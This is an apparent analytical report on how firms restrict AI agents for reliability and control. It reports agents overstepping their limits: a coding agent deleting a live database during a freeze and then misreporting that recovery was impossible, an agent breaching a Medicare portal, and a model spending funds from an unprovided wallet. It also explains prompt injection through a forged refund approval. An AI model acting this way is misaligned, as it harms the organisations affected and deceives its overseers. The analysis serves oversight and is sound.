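Automatic tests cost almost nothing to run, but they check only what somebody thought to test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of a set of human changes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted for their inconsistency. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes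 that passed a popular benchmark's tests. They rejected some for style and others because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work, so current agents probably do better. Still, the experiment shows that passing tests is weak evidence that a change doesn't need human review.

AI reviewers can judge things that fixed tests can't, and developers like them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 percent of users said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used it found it no easier to keep up with reviews. Those with the longest queues may have been the first to try it, so the survey can't show that AI review fails to help. In *GDPval*, an automatic grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time,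 almost as often as the experts agreed with one another (71 percent).

The main danger is that the checker makes the same mistake as the agent. Two checkers that each miss 30 percent of errors will together miss only 9 percent if their mistakes are independent, but still 30 percent if they miss the same ones. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to give companies false confidence. The best evidence so far is more encouraging. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because different systems caught different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information the paper needed.

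Litvak didn't count false alarms, which a person would have to sort through, so the pooled result may be expensive to use. The papers were also written by people and had errors planted in them, which makes the test easier than checking the output of a similar model, as a company would need to do. If a refund agent misreads an ambiguous returns policy, a second model may well misread it the same way and approve the refund. A fixed rule that no refund may exceed the price paid avoids this problem, but it will let through every wrong refund up to that price.

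## How firms restrict agents to put them into use

Companies can also use an unreliable agent by limiting what it does. An agent that takes ten steps has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a hundred, and an agent that can only read files can't delete them. This explains why developers in the study by Pan and colleagues ranked reliability as their biggest challenge even though their agents were already serving real users.

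The researchers interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and received 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Of those responses, 86 described agents in production or pilots. Every question was optional, so most results rest on fewer answers. Of the 60 agents with data on autonomy, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Of the 31 teams that described how they evaluated their agents, 74 percent relied on people to judge the output.

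Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows, in which developers set the order of tasks and the agent makes decisions only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent upgraded software inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system, and automatic tests checked its changes before they took effect.

Frequent stops help because errors add up over a long task. In a task of a hundred steps, a person who checks every ten can keep a mistake in the first ten from spoiling the other ninety, even though the agent itself is no better.

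Other restrictions limit the damage an agent can do. Six of the 20 teams let their agents read data but change nothing, and three used sandboxes. One team gave its agent simplified commands so it never touched live systems directly. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could still get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. Just over half of the surveyed agents mainly served the company's own employees, who can often catch an error before it reaches a customer.

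Pan and colleagues asked teams to rank their challenges, but only 29 answered. Eleven teams (38 percent) put "core technical performance" first, twelve put data or integration first, five (17 percent) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3 percent) chose transparency and governance. Core technical performance covers robustness, scalability, speed and computing resources as well as reliability, so a team whose agent was accurate but slow could have chosen it. The interviews are better evidence that reliability matters, because teams said they had restricted their agents to keep them reliable.

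The low ranking for governance may reflect who answered, since most respondents who gave their role were engineers. By contrast, 75 percent of the executives in KPMG's survey for the last quarter of 2025 called security, compliance and auditability the most critical requirements for deploying agents.

When the researchers added prototypes and research systems to their sample of deployed agents, agents typically took more steps without a person. They concluded that developers tighten the limits as they approach production, which would mean that unreliability reduces autonomy but companies still get their agent. Another possibility is that agents needing long unsupervised runs never reached production. Unreliability would then keep some agents out of use altogether, and a survey of deployed agents would miss them.

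Developers have since replaced the models these teams used, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, with successors that can handle longer tasks. Some companies have probably loosened their limits as a result, but companies don't automatically do so when a better model is available. One team kept older models running because newer ones broke workflows it had built around the old models' behaviour.

### An agent for insurance approvals

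One of the 20 teams built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. A second model scores how confident it is in each result. Experts review the low-scoring results and a random sample of the others, and the agent assists nurses rather than replacing them.

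When a doctor orders a knee scan, for example, the fixed sequence requires the agent to check the patient's coverage before it judges medical necessity. A nurse who finds a mistake can also tell which stage it came from. Expert review matters because the team otherwise learns of a bad request only later, through lost money or delayed treatment.

The restrictions also prevent the agent from doing some useful work. If the patient's file lacks a physiotherapist's notes, for example, a person might phone the clinic and ask for them, but an agent confined to three tasks can only report that they are missing.

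The hospital may get most of the agent's benefit while keeping the nurse. Teams in the study said agents that took several minutes were still about ten times faster than people. Suppose a nurse needs 50 minutes to prepare a request, while the agent needs five and the nurse then spends ten checking its work. The hospital saves 40 minutes of the nurse's time. Removing the nurse would save only ten more and let every error through. The refund shop gains much less from a supervised agent, because checking a refund takes nearly as much work as handling it.

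These savings are in working time. The patient may not get an answer any sooner, because an agent may finish in the evening and the nurse may not read the file until the next morning. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, so they could tolerate a wait for approval. The other five needed immediate responses. Two of them built voice agents, which can't keep callers waiting while a supervisor approves each sentence.

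Read-only access has a similar drawback. Another team's agent investigates failures in live computer systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, but an engineer has to carry out the plan. A wrong diagnosis alone therefore can't make the failure worse. But if the system goes down at night, the company has to wait for the engineer even when the agent quickly found the right fix.

Even better agents might still need a nurse to oversee them. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and other people who work with AI in American healthcare. They found that systems sold as autonomous ran under near-total human oversight because of regulation and liability as well as safety. Under American malpractice law, doctors can be held responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring good advice. A hospital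 may therefore want a person to sign every request even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the person does. In that case, making the agent more reliable wouldn't give it more autonomy, although unreliability may have been the original reason for the rule.

### Rules set by executives

Large companies also set general limits on what agents may do. The table shows the share of leaders at large American companies who reported each restriction in KPMG's quarterly surveys. A dash means the published results for that quarter give no comparable figure.

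| Restriction (%) | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to sensitive data without human oversight | 45 | 63 | 60 | – | – | – |
| A person validates outputs but doesn't oversee each action | 25 | 42 | – | 57 | 52 | – |
| Autonomous decisions prohibited in high-risk uses | – | – | – | 43 | – | 49 |

The second restriction, checking only the final output, leaves the agent free to take all the steps in between. The share of leaders choosing this approach roughly doubled in a year. Many companies seem to be giving agents more freedom in ordinary work while keeping them away from certain data and decisions. The rise from 43 to 49 percent in the last row is small and could be due to chance.

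Deployment grew over the same period, as we'd expect if restrictions help companies put agents to use. The growth doesn't show that they do, since a company with more agents also has more reason to write rules for them.

Some of the rules depend on agents' confidence in their own work, which is a poor guide to whether they succeeded. When KPMG asked leaders in spring 2026 what leads them to override an AI output, the two most common answers were a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements (47 percent) and a confidence or quality score below a set limit (43 percent). In Princeton's tests, agents' stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, so a company relying on it would miss many errors. A third of leaders in the KPMG survey said that people made overrides case by case, without formal criteria.

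Surveys of other companies also find that most limit agents rather than ban them. Fortune (2025) reports a Harvard Business Review survey in which 43 percent of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business. In a more recent Deloitte survey, 40 percent let AI carry out at least some decisions or actions without human approval.

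At least in software, agents seem to be moving from read-only access to tools that let them act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 public tools that developers can connect to agents. Tools for taking action, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. These tools are harder to restrict because a single permission covers a huge number of possible actions.

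Stein estimated use from downloads and couldn't see whether agents called the tools afterwards. Software tools also made up 90 percent of downloads, so the trend is weak evidence about hospitals or banks.

### How much freedom users give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what people let an agent do, rather than what they report in surveys. Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted in its coding agent, Claude Code, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

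Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40 percent. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving every action to watching and stepping in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers a more worrying explanation for growing autonomy, which is that using agents wears away the attention and skill people need to oversee them. The interruptions are some evidence against this, since users who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more.

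Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Eighty percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude sometimes wrongly classified actions as involving a person, so the true share is probably below 73 percent.

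A low rate per action can still mean a substantial risk per task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions per task would take at least one irreversible action in 55 percent of its tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as emailing customers. They may also be rare because companies don't let agents take them, in which case the low rate shows that the restrictions work, not that they are unnecessary.

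### Does unused autonomy show excess caution?

Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, companies could give agents more freedom without waiting for better models, and unreliability would explain less of their caution.

Part of the argument compares the longest turns, in which Claude ran for about 42 minutes, with METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, half the time. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Claude works seven times faster than a person, a 42-minute turn contains about five hours of human work and the gap between the figures disappears.

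A 50 percent success rate is also a poor standard for what an agent can handle. METR estimated that, at 80 percent success, the same model could complete only tasks that take a human less than an hour. Someone who needs a higher success rate than that has good reason to delegate much smaller tasks. Short turns needn't show caution, since a programmer who asks for a one-line fix gets a short turn however much they trust the agent.

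Anthropic also found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when it released new models. This suggests that growing trust or product improvements played a part. However, people may take weeks to change their habits after a release, and a changing mix of users could hide a jump. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It looks like people gave the agent more freedom as it became more reliable, which supports the reliability explanation.

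Users may also keep some decisions because they want to make them. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction from an expert in the task led to about twelve actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Experts frame their requests more precisely, so novices may leave some autonomy unused because they have difficulty explaining what they want, a problem that a more reliable agent wouldn't fully solve.

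The remaining caution makes sense if it prevents enough rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose a person must approve every action, at a cost of c. The approval is worth its cost if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that an action is dangerous, d is the share of dangerous actions that the person catches, and L is the loss from one that gets through. If an approval takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, c is about 25 cents. Let L be $50,000.

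An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides an estimate of d. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. Because mistakes are so expensive, approval is still worthwhile under the formula if more than about one action in 27,000 is dangerous.

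Human approval is harder to justify once the company has a better safeguard. In auto mode, a separate automatic check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It caught 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. With the same costs, human approval is now worthwhile only if more than about one action in 1,100 is dangerous. A company where one action in 10,000 is dangerous had good reason to approve every action before auto mode but no longer does, even though the agent itself is no more reliable.

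The testers had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also benefits when customers let Claude run for longer. But everyday use also suggests that many approvals involve little thought. Users approved 97 percent of requests to take an action but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, so many users had already given Claude more freedom than the default settings did, with less protection than auto mode offers.

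Companies have moved more slowly than individuals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and teams in August 2026 but left it optional at first for enterprise customers, so their administrators could review the change. It says teams and enterprises using auto mode produce about 25 percent more code changes, but the most enthusiastic users may have been more productive anyway, and someone still has to review the extra code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

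*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives a worked example in which an agent can carry out whole workflows on a data platform, but the company lets it act only under supervision. As the company gets better at undoing the agent's changes, it can grant the agent more freedom without changing the model, and it can take that freedom back if conditions worsen. The company limits the agent's autonomy because its own ability to recover from mistakes is limited, which is a control problem.

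Giving agents more autonomy is probably easiest to justify in coding, because programmers can test code and usually undo changes to it. An automatic check can detect a command that deletes a database, but it would have much more trouble detecting a plausible but wrong judgement that a patient doesn't need a knee scan, so a hospital has better reason to keep the nurse.

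## Control failures, security, and how firms respond

When an agent misbehaves, companies usually withdraw it or restrict what it may do, and keep using agents. Control failures therefore seem to reduce the autonomy companies give agents more than they deter companies from adopting them.

An online shop can lose control of its refund agent in several ways. The agent may exceed its instructions, for instance by changing a customer's address when its job was only to issue a refund. A customer may also manipulate it with a message that it mistakes for an instruction from the shop, which is known as prompt injection. After either failure, the shop may be unable to work out what the agent did or to undo it. A better model should exceed its instructions less often, but the shop would still need to keep records to trace the agent's actions.

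### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The system was under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, but the agent still had permission to change the database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent obeyed it.

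The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly calls the recovery lucky, since Lemkin had to go against the agent's advice. A company needs a way to check and restore its data without relying on the agent's account of the damage.

Replit responded by automatically separating the databases used for development from the live ones. It also improved its tools for undoing changes and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code. None of this required a better model. The separation makes development slightly less convenient, because someone has to move finished work into the live system.

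Lemkin first asked how anyone could use such a tool in production. After Replit made changes, he called them good steps but said the technology wasn't quite ready for many commercial uses. He also said next time he would challenge the agent's claims about what it had done. He is only one customer, but he came to trust agents less without giving up on them.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a similar loss of control, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. In these cases the agent had far wider permissions than its task required.

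### Incidents at AI laboratories

The most alarming incidents of 2026 happened at the companies that build the models. In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. The agent was not supposed to enter private systems, but after failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, it found a weakness in the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or deleted anything.

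OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. Its security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but it didn't email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent money from the wallet to complete a task. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation runs, extended its monitoring to all of these runs, and strengthened its security.

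The models' written reasoning is useful evidence about what went wrong. In both cases, the model considered whether the action was ethical or permitted, then went ahead. The model that spent the money reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A clearer instruction might therefore have made little difference, but a model with no internet access couldn't have reached the wallet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and the companies using their agents keep this kind of information for investigators.

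Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had permission to attack targets in a simulation and were told they had no internet access. But people had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet, and the targets turned out to be real. In one case, TechSpot reports, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and opened a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. Anthropic responded with real-time monitoring, more secure test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

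The incidents were rare. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It missed a fourth because its search overlooked some of the records. A wider search of 481 million records then found nothing else as serious. The low rate is reassuring, but the reviews are less reassuring about control because they found the break-ins only afterwards.

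These cases are weak evidence about the agents companies buy. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the Australian incidents happened during internal training and evaluation, and the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Anthropic had also switched off its normal protections against hacking, as is standard in such tests. A refund agent with access to one payment system has far fewer opportunities to do harm.

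The public record also reflects who publishes incidents more than where they happen. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of which METR believes happened during real use. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. The document also includes two incidents shared anonymously by companies that took part in a METR assessment. A bank whose agent emails the wrong customers has little reason to announce it, so the shortage of published cases from banks doesn't show that their agents behave well.

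### Messages that manipulate an agent

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can't always tell them apart. For example, a customer might write on a return form that the manager has already approved the refund. A clerk would ask which manager approved it, but an agent might treat the sentence as part of its instructions and pay. The same thing can happen when an agent reads an email, web page or attached document written to mislead it.

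Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of manipulative messages. If an attacker sends 100 different ones, each with an independent chance of getting through, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will. The attacker can then reuse the message that worked.

Attackers also choose which mistakes the agent makes. If the shop's agent wrongly approves 1 percent of 1,000 requests a week, at $40 each, the shop loses $400 a week. But if a customer finds wording that always works and posts it online, 200 people could use it to claim $50 each, and the shop would lose $10,000. An agent that handles honest requests very well could still fail this way, and Princeton's reliability tests included no attackers.

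The most dependable protection is a restriction that still holds when the agent has been fooled. For example, if the agent's login gives access only to the orders of the customer it is dealing with, no message can make it reveal another customer's address. But the restriction also makes the agent less useful. It could no longer detect, say, that someone had claimed for the same broken kettle from two accounts.

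Companies don't always maintain such restrictions well. Plumb links to a VentureBeat survey in which 22 of 37 companies that enforced permissions for agents still had agents sharing credentials. If the refund agent shares a login with the warehouse agent, anyone who manipulates one may gain the access of both. The shop's records may also not show which agent acted.

Prompt injection should hold back some uses much more than others. The risk is highest when an agent reads what strangers write and can also spend money or see private data, as in customer service or handling email. It is much lower for an agent that sorts a company's own invoices and has no internet connection. A company worried about prompt injection can therefore start with internal work, so the risk would limit how widely it uses agents but not prevent it from using them.

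### Whether customers tightened permissions

Plumb reports that the share of companies willing to let agents change live systems without human review has fallen, based on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. This is the most direct sign that companies are pulling back.

| Measure (%) | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes, or are building towards it | 75 | 56 |
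| The same, among people with the final say on buying AI | 88 | 61 |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20 | 42 |
| Use OpenAI's tools for evaluating agents | 31 | 59 |
| Expect human review to be the fastest-growing reliability investment | 31 | 30 |

The first three rows cover only organisations that deploy autonomous agents. About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at such organisations. If the surveys had used random samples, the fall from 75 to 56 percent would be statistically significant even with as few as 30 July respondents from these organisations.

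But the samples weren't random. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. One known difference between the groups makes the fall more convincing. People with the final say on purchases made up 44 percent of respondents in July and 53 percent in August. They were more willing than others to allow unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have pushed August's figure up.

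The figures for OpenAI's evaluation tools are more worrying because their reported use nearly doubled in a month, faster than companies normally adopt new testing software. The August survey probably reached a rather different set of companies, which may also explain some of the fall in willingness.

The July figure may also have been unusually high. In what was apparently the June survey, which Machine Learning Times reposted, two thirds of respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. The fall from two thirds to 56 percent is about eleven points, which could be chance if the two samples were about the same size. However, if the June figure included organisations without autonomous agents, the comparable share would have been higher, and the July figure would not stand out.

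Some of the fall may also come from companies abandoning plans rather than restricting agents they already run. In August, 32 percent of organisations with agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, and another 24 percent, also counted in the total, were building towards it.

Companies had good reason to become more careful. In August, 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that, within the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. After such a failure, a company might well keep a person in charge of approvals even while it buys more testing tools.

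Yet VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reported in July that enterprises harmed by a bad evaluation were the most likely to remove people from the process. One explanation is that they use agents more. A company that runs fifty agents will have more failures than one that runs two, and it also has more to gain from reviewing less. In that case, the failures didn't prevent these companies from cutting human review, even though they weren't the reason for it.

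News about the AI laboratories may have contributed to companies' caution in August. Before the August survey, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, and nine days later, on 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But VentureBeat's data don't show why companies became more careful. The Medicare breach can't be the reason, because even the Australian government didn't know about it until September.

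### Companies that withdrew an agent

Sinch, which sells the infrastructure companies use to message and call their customers, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries. Its *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74 percent of organisations with a live agent for customer communications had rolled one back or shut one down because of a governance failure. About 31 percent named a leak of personal or customer data, the most common cause. About 21 percent named invented answers or risk to the brand, and 17 percent named a lack of auditability.

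The three-in-four figure covers only companies that had an AI agent in production. The University of Georgia's summary, *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, omits this condition. According to Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 62 percent of the companies surveyed met it, so about 46 percent of all those surveyed had withdrawn an agent.

Companies also reported only whether this had *ever* happened. A company that paused one agent for an afternoon would answer yes, as would a company that abandoned agents for good. If a company had three agents, each with an independent 36 percent chance of being withdrawn at some point, it would have a 74 percent chance of withdrawing at least one. The survey therefore doesn't show what share of agents companies have withdrawn, or for how long.

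Withdrawals were slightly more common, at 81 percent, among organisations that considered their safeguards fully mature. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures that others miss. That is plausible, but these organisations may also have run more agents for longer. Sinch found that, at least in financial services, companies with more mature safeguards were further along in deploying agents. Organisations with mature safeguards may also find it easier to withdraw an agent, in which case some withdrawals are evidence that their controls worked.

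Sinch's answers don't show how many of the data leaks involved an attacker. An agent could leak a customer's address because somebody manipulated it or because it looked up the wrong order. More accurate lookups would prevent the accident but might not stop the attacker, while a login limited to one customer's orders would prevent both.

"Lack of auditability" is also ambiguous. Sinch takes it to mean that companies couldn't diagnose what had gone wrong. But an auditor might also object to an agent with no known mistakes because the company couldn't prove it had made none. In that case, better records would have kept the agent running, but making it more reliable would not have.

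Sinch argues that the underlying problem is communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. But Sinch's own results show that confidence is a poor measure of success. Among organisations that felt confident, 75 percent had withdrawn an agent, about the same as the overall rate. The correlation may simply reflect that people who are happy with their suppliers are also optimistic about AI.

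Withdrawing agents doesn't seem to have led companies to give up on them. In Sinch's survey, 98 percent of respondents were increasing their investment in AI in 2026, and 88 percent expected to have a customer-facing agent in production by the end of the year. These are statements of intent, though, and companies that gave up on agents entirely may have been less likely to answer.

The failures do make agents more expensive. In Sinch's survey, 84 percent of engineering teams spent at least half their time on safeguards, and teams with agents in production spent more time on them than teams without. When an agent goes offline, its work returns to people, and 35 percent of organisations named the extra load on support staff as the main consequence. If the refund agent can do the work of four clerks but the shop keeps two of them in case it has to switch the agent off, it loses half its saving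 on wages, even if the agent stays on.

### Rising confidence

KPMG's surveys of large American companies point in the opposite direction from VentureBeat's. KPMG reported in September 2026 that the share of leaders confident they could manage AI risks at scale had risen from 57 percent in the second quarter to 73 percent in the third. The share deploying agents also rose. KPMG links the two increases, saying that stronger safeguards let companies proceed more confidently.

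Both surveys could be right, because VentureBeat asked about letting agents change live systems without human review, while KPMG asked about managing AI risks in general. A leader might feel more confident because the company has decided to keep people in charge of risky changes. KPMG also found other controls spreading. Seventy percent of companies used dashboards to monitor performance in real time, and 74 percent required a cost review before approving a project, up from 61 percent a quarter earlier.

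However, executives' confidence isn't evidence that their agents are under control. In Sinch's survey, 77 percent of technical leaders reported withdrawals, compared with 69 percent of business leaders. Executives may therefore feel confident partly because they haven't heard about the failures. But a mistaken belief can affect adoption as much as a correct one, because an executive who wrongly thinks the agents are under control will still approve more of them.

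### Liability, insurance and regulation

Healthcare is the clearest case of legal rules changing how companies use agents. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that liability and regulation there helped keep supposedly autonomous systems under human oversight. Healthcare organisations may also stop agents before launch. In Sinch's survey, they turned the fewest pilots into production agents of any industry, yet their rate of withdrawal afterwards was only one point above average. Strict approval before launch could explain the low number of production agents, but so could old computer systems, and Sinch found that healthcare looked much like other industries on 19 measures of compliance and privacy.

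Sinch's survey offers limited evidence that privacy enforcement led French organisations to withdraw AI agents. Ninety percent of the French organisations surveyed had withdrawn an agent, and Sinch attributes this to enforcement by the CNIL, France's privacy regulator. It links 42 percent of the French withdrawals to personal data, but the figure was 41 percent in Latin America, where the CNIL has no role. To show that the regulator caused the withdrawals, Sinch would need cases in which a company acted because of an order, an investigation or legal advice.

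Australia's response to the Medicare breach is too recent to have blocked the pilots of 2025 or to explain slow adoption so far. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the breach strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes plans for a new regulator. Some companies may wait to see the rules before they deploy agents.

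Insurance could matter most for companies that can't absorb a rare, large loss. Suppose the refund agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of leaking customers' data and costing the small shop $200,000. The expected loss is $200 a year, which the agent's savings would easily cover. But if the shop's insurance excludes losses caused by AI, a single leak could bankrupt it. A large retailer could pay for the same leak out of a week's profits. If the small shop would launch the agent as soon as an insurer agreed to cover such losses, then the exclusion is what is holding it back.

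Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use agents unchecked when others bear the losses. Stricter liability would make AI developers and their customers pay for more of the damage they cause to outsiders, such as the agency whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent entered. This would probably slow some deployments but also give companies a stronger reason to invest in permissions, monitoring and ways to undo mistakes.

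### Models that developers hold back

Control problems can also slow adoption before a model reaches any customer. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of AI misbehavior and said it didn't believe the industry had solved alignment (making models act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports the statement, which OpenAI made even though it makes money by selling more capable models.

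Two months later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

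If developers withhold these models, a hospital can't use them, however good its own safeguards are. It may have to keep using a less accurate agent because the developer can't yet control the better one. The hospital would experience this as a reliability problem, although the developer's control problem would be the cause.

Withheld models are more likely to slow adoption from now on than to explain its pace up to mid-2026. When McKinsey's survey closed in June, 60 percent of large companies weren't yet scaling any agents, even with the models they could already buy.

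## Integration, data and reorganised work

Some companies may be slow to scale agents because of their own computer systems, records and routines. If these are the main obstacles, a more reliable model will not remove them.

### An invoice agent, from demonstration to production

Suppose a manufacturer receives 5,000 invoices a month. In a demonstration, an agent reads each invoice, checks it against the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, and schedules the payment. It gets 98 of 100 sample invoices right. But the finance team chose the samples and put all the matching records in one folder.

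To handle real invoices, the agent needs access to a shared mailbox, the purchasing system, the warehouse records and the payment ledger, and a different manager controls each of them. Many finance departments also don't let the same employee add a supplier and approve a payment, because that person could invent a supplier and pay it. An agent with access to everything would break this rule. A more reliable model wouldn't help much, since the rule applies to trusted employees too. The company has to split the work between agents with separate permissions or leave approval to a person.

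The warehouse program dates from the 1990s and has no interface that other software can use. An engineer could build one, or the agent could use the program as a clerk does, by reading the screen and typing. A better model would make the second approach much more reliable. If each invoice takes six screens and the agent handles each screen correctly 98 percent of the time, it gets only 0.98⁶ ≈ 89 percent of invoices right and mishandles about 570 a month. At 99.9 percent per screen, it mishandles about 30, and the company may never need an engineer to build the interface. Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the reliability of computer use was one of the things holding back deployment. He said scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a little over a year.

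An agent processing invoices may find that the purchasing system and the ledger list different bank accounts for the same supplier. A careless model will pay into one of them, and even a careful model that detects the conflict can't work out which account is current if both records look equally good, so somebody has to phone the supplier. Suppose 200 invoices a month, 4 percent of the total, have a conflict like this, with both accounts equally likely to be right. If the agent has to choose, it will get half of them wrong on average, so no model can average more than 98 percent accuracy. If it refers them to a person instead, every invoice can be paid correctly, but someone has to check 200 a month. Avoiding both the errors and the checking requires correcting the supplier list.

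Some of the information the agent needs isn't in any record. The clerks know to pay one small supplier early because it once nearly ran out of cash, and to hold a certain contractor's invoices until the site manager has seen the work. According to a talk published by IT Revolution, Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick wrote in an essay that unwritten rules and undocumented processes are one reason organisations find AI hard to adopt. Even an agent that made fewer mistakes would have to request this information and store the answer.

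Even if these problems are solved, the agent may not get suppliers paid any sooner. Suppose a clerk spends ten minutes on an invoice that takes twelve days to pay, mostly because it waits for a department head's signature. The agent saves the ten minutes, but to shorten the twelve days the company has to change the approval rule, for instance by automatically paying any invoice under $1,000 that matches the order and the delivery. A more reliable agent makes the new rule safer, but the finance director still has to adopt it. The clerks' jobs also change, from entering invoices to settling disputes with suppliers, which some may not want to do. Forrester likewise says that agents added to workflows designed around human speed save time on tasks but don't change much else.

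### Evidence on data and old systems

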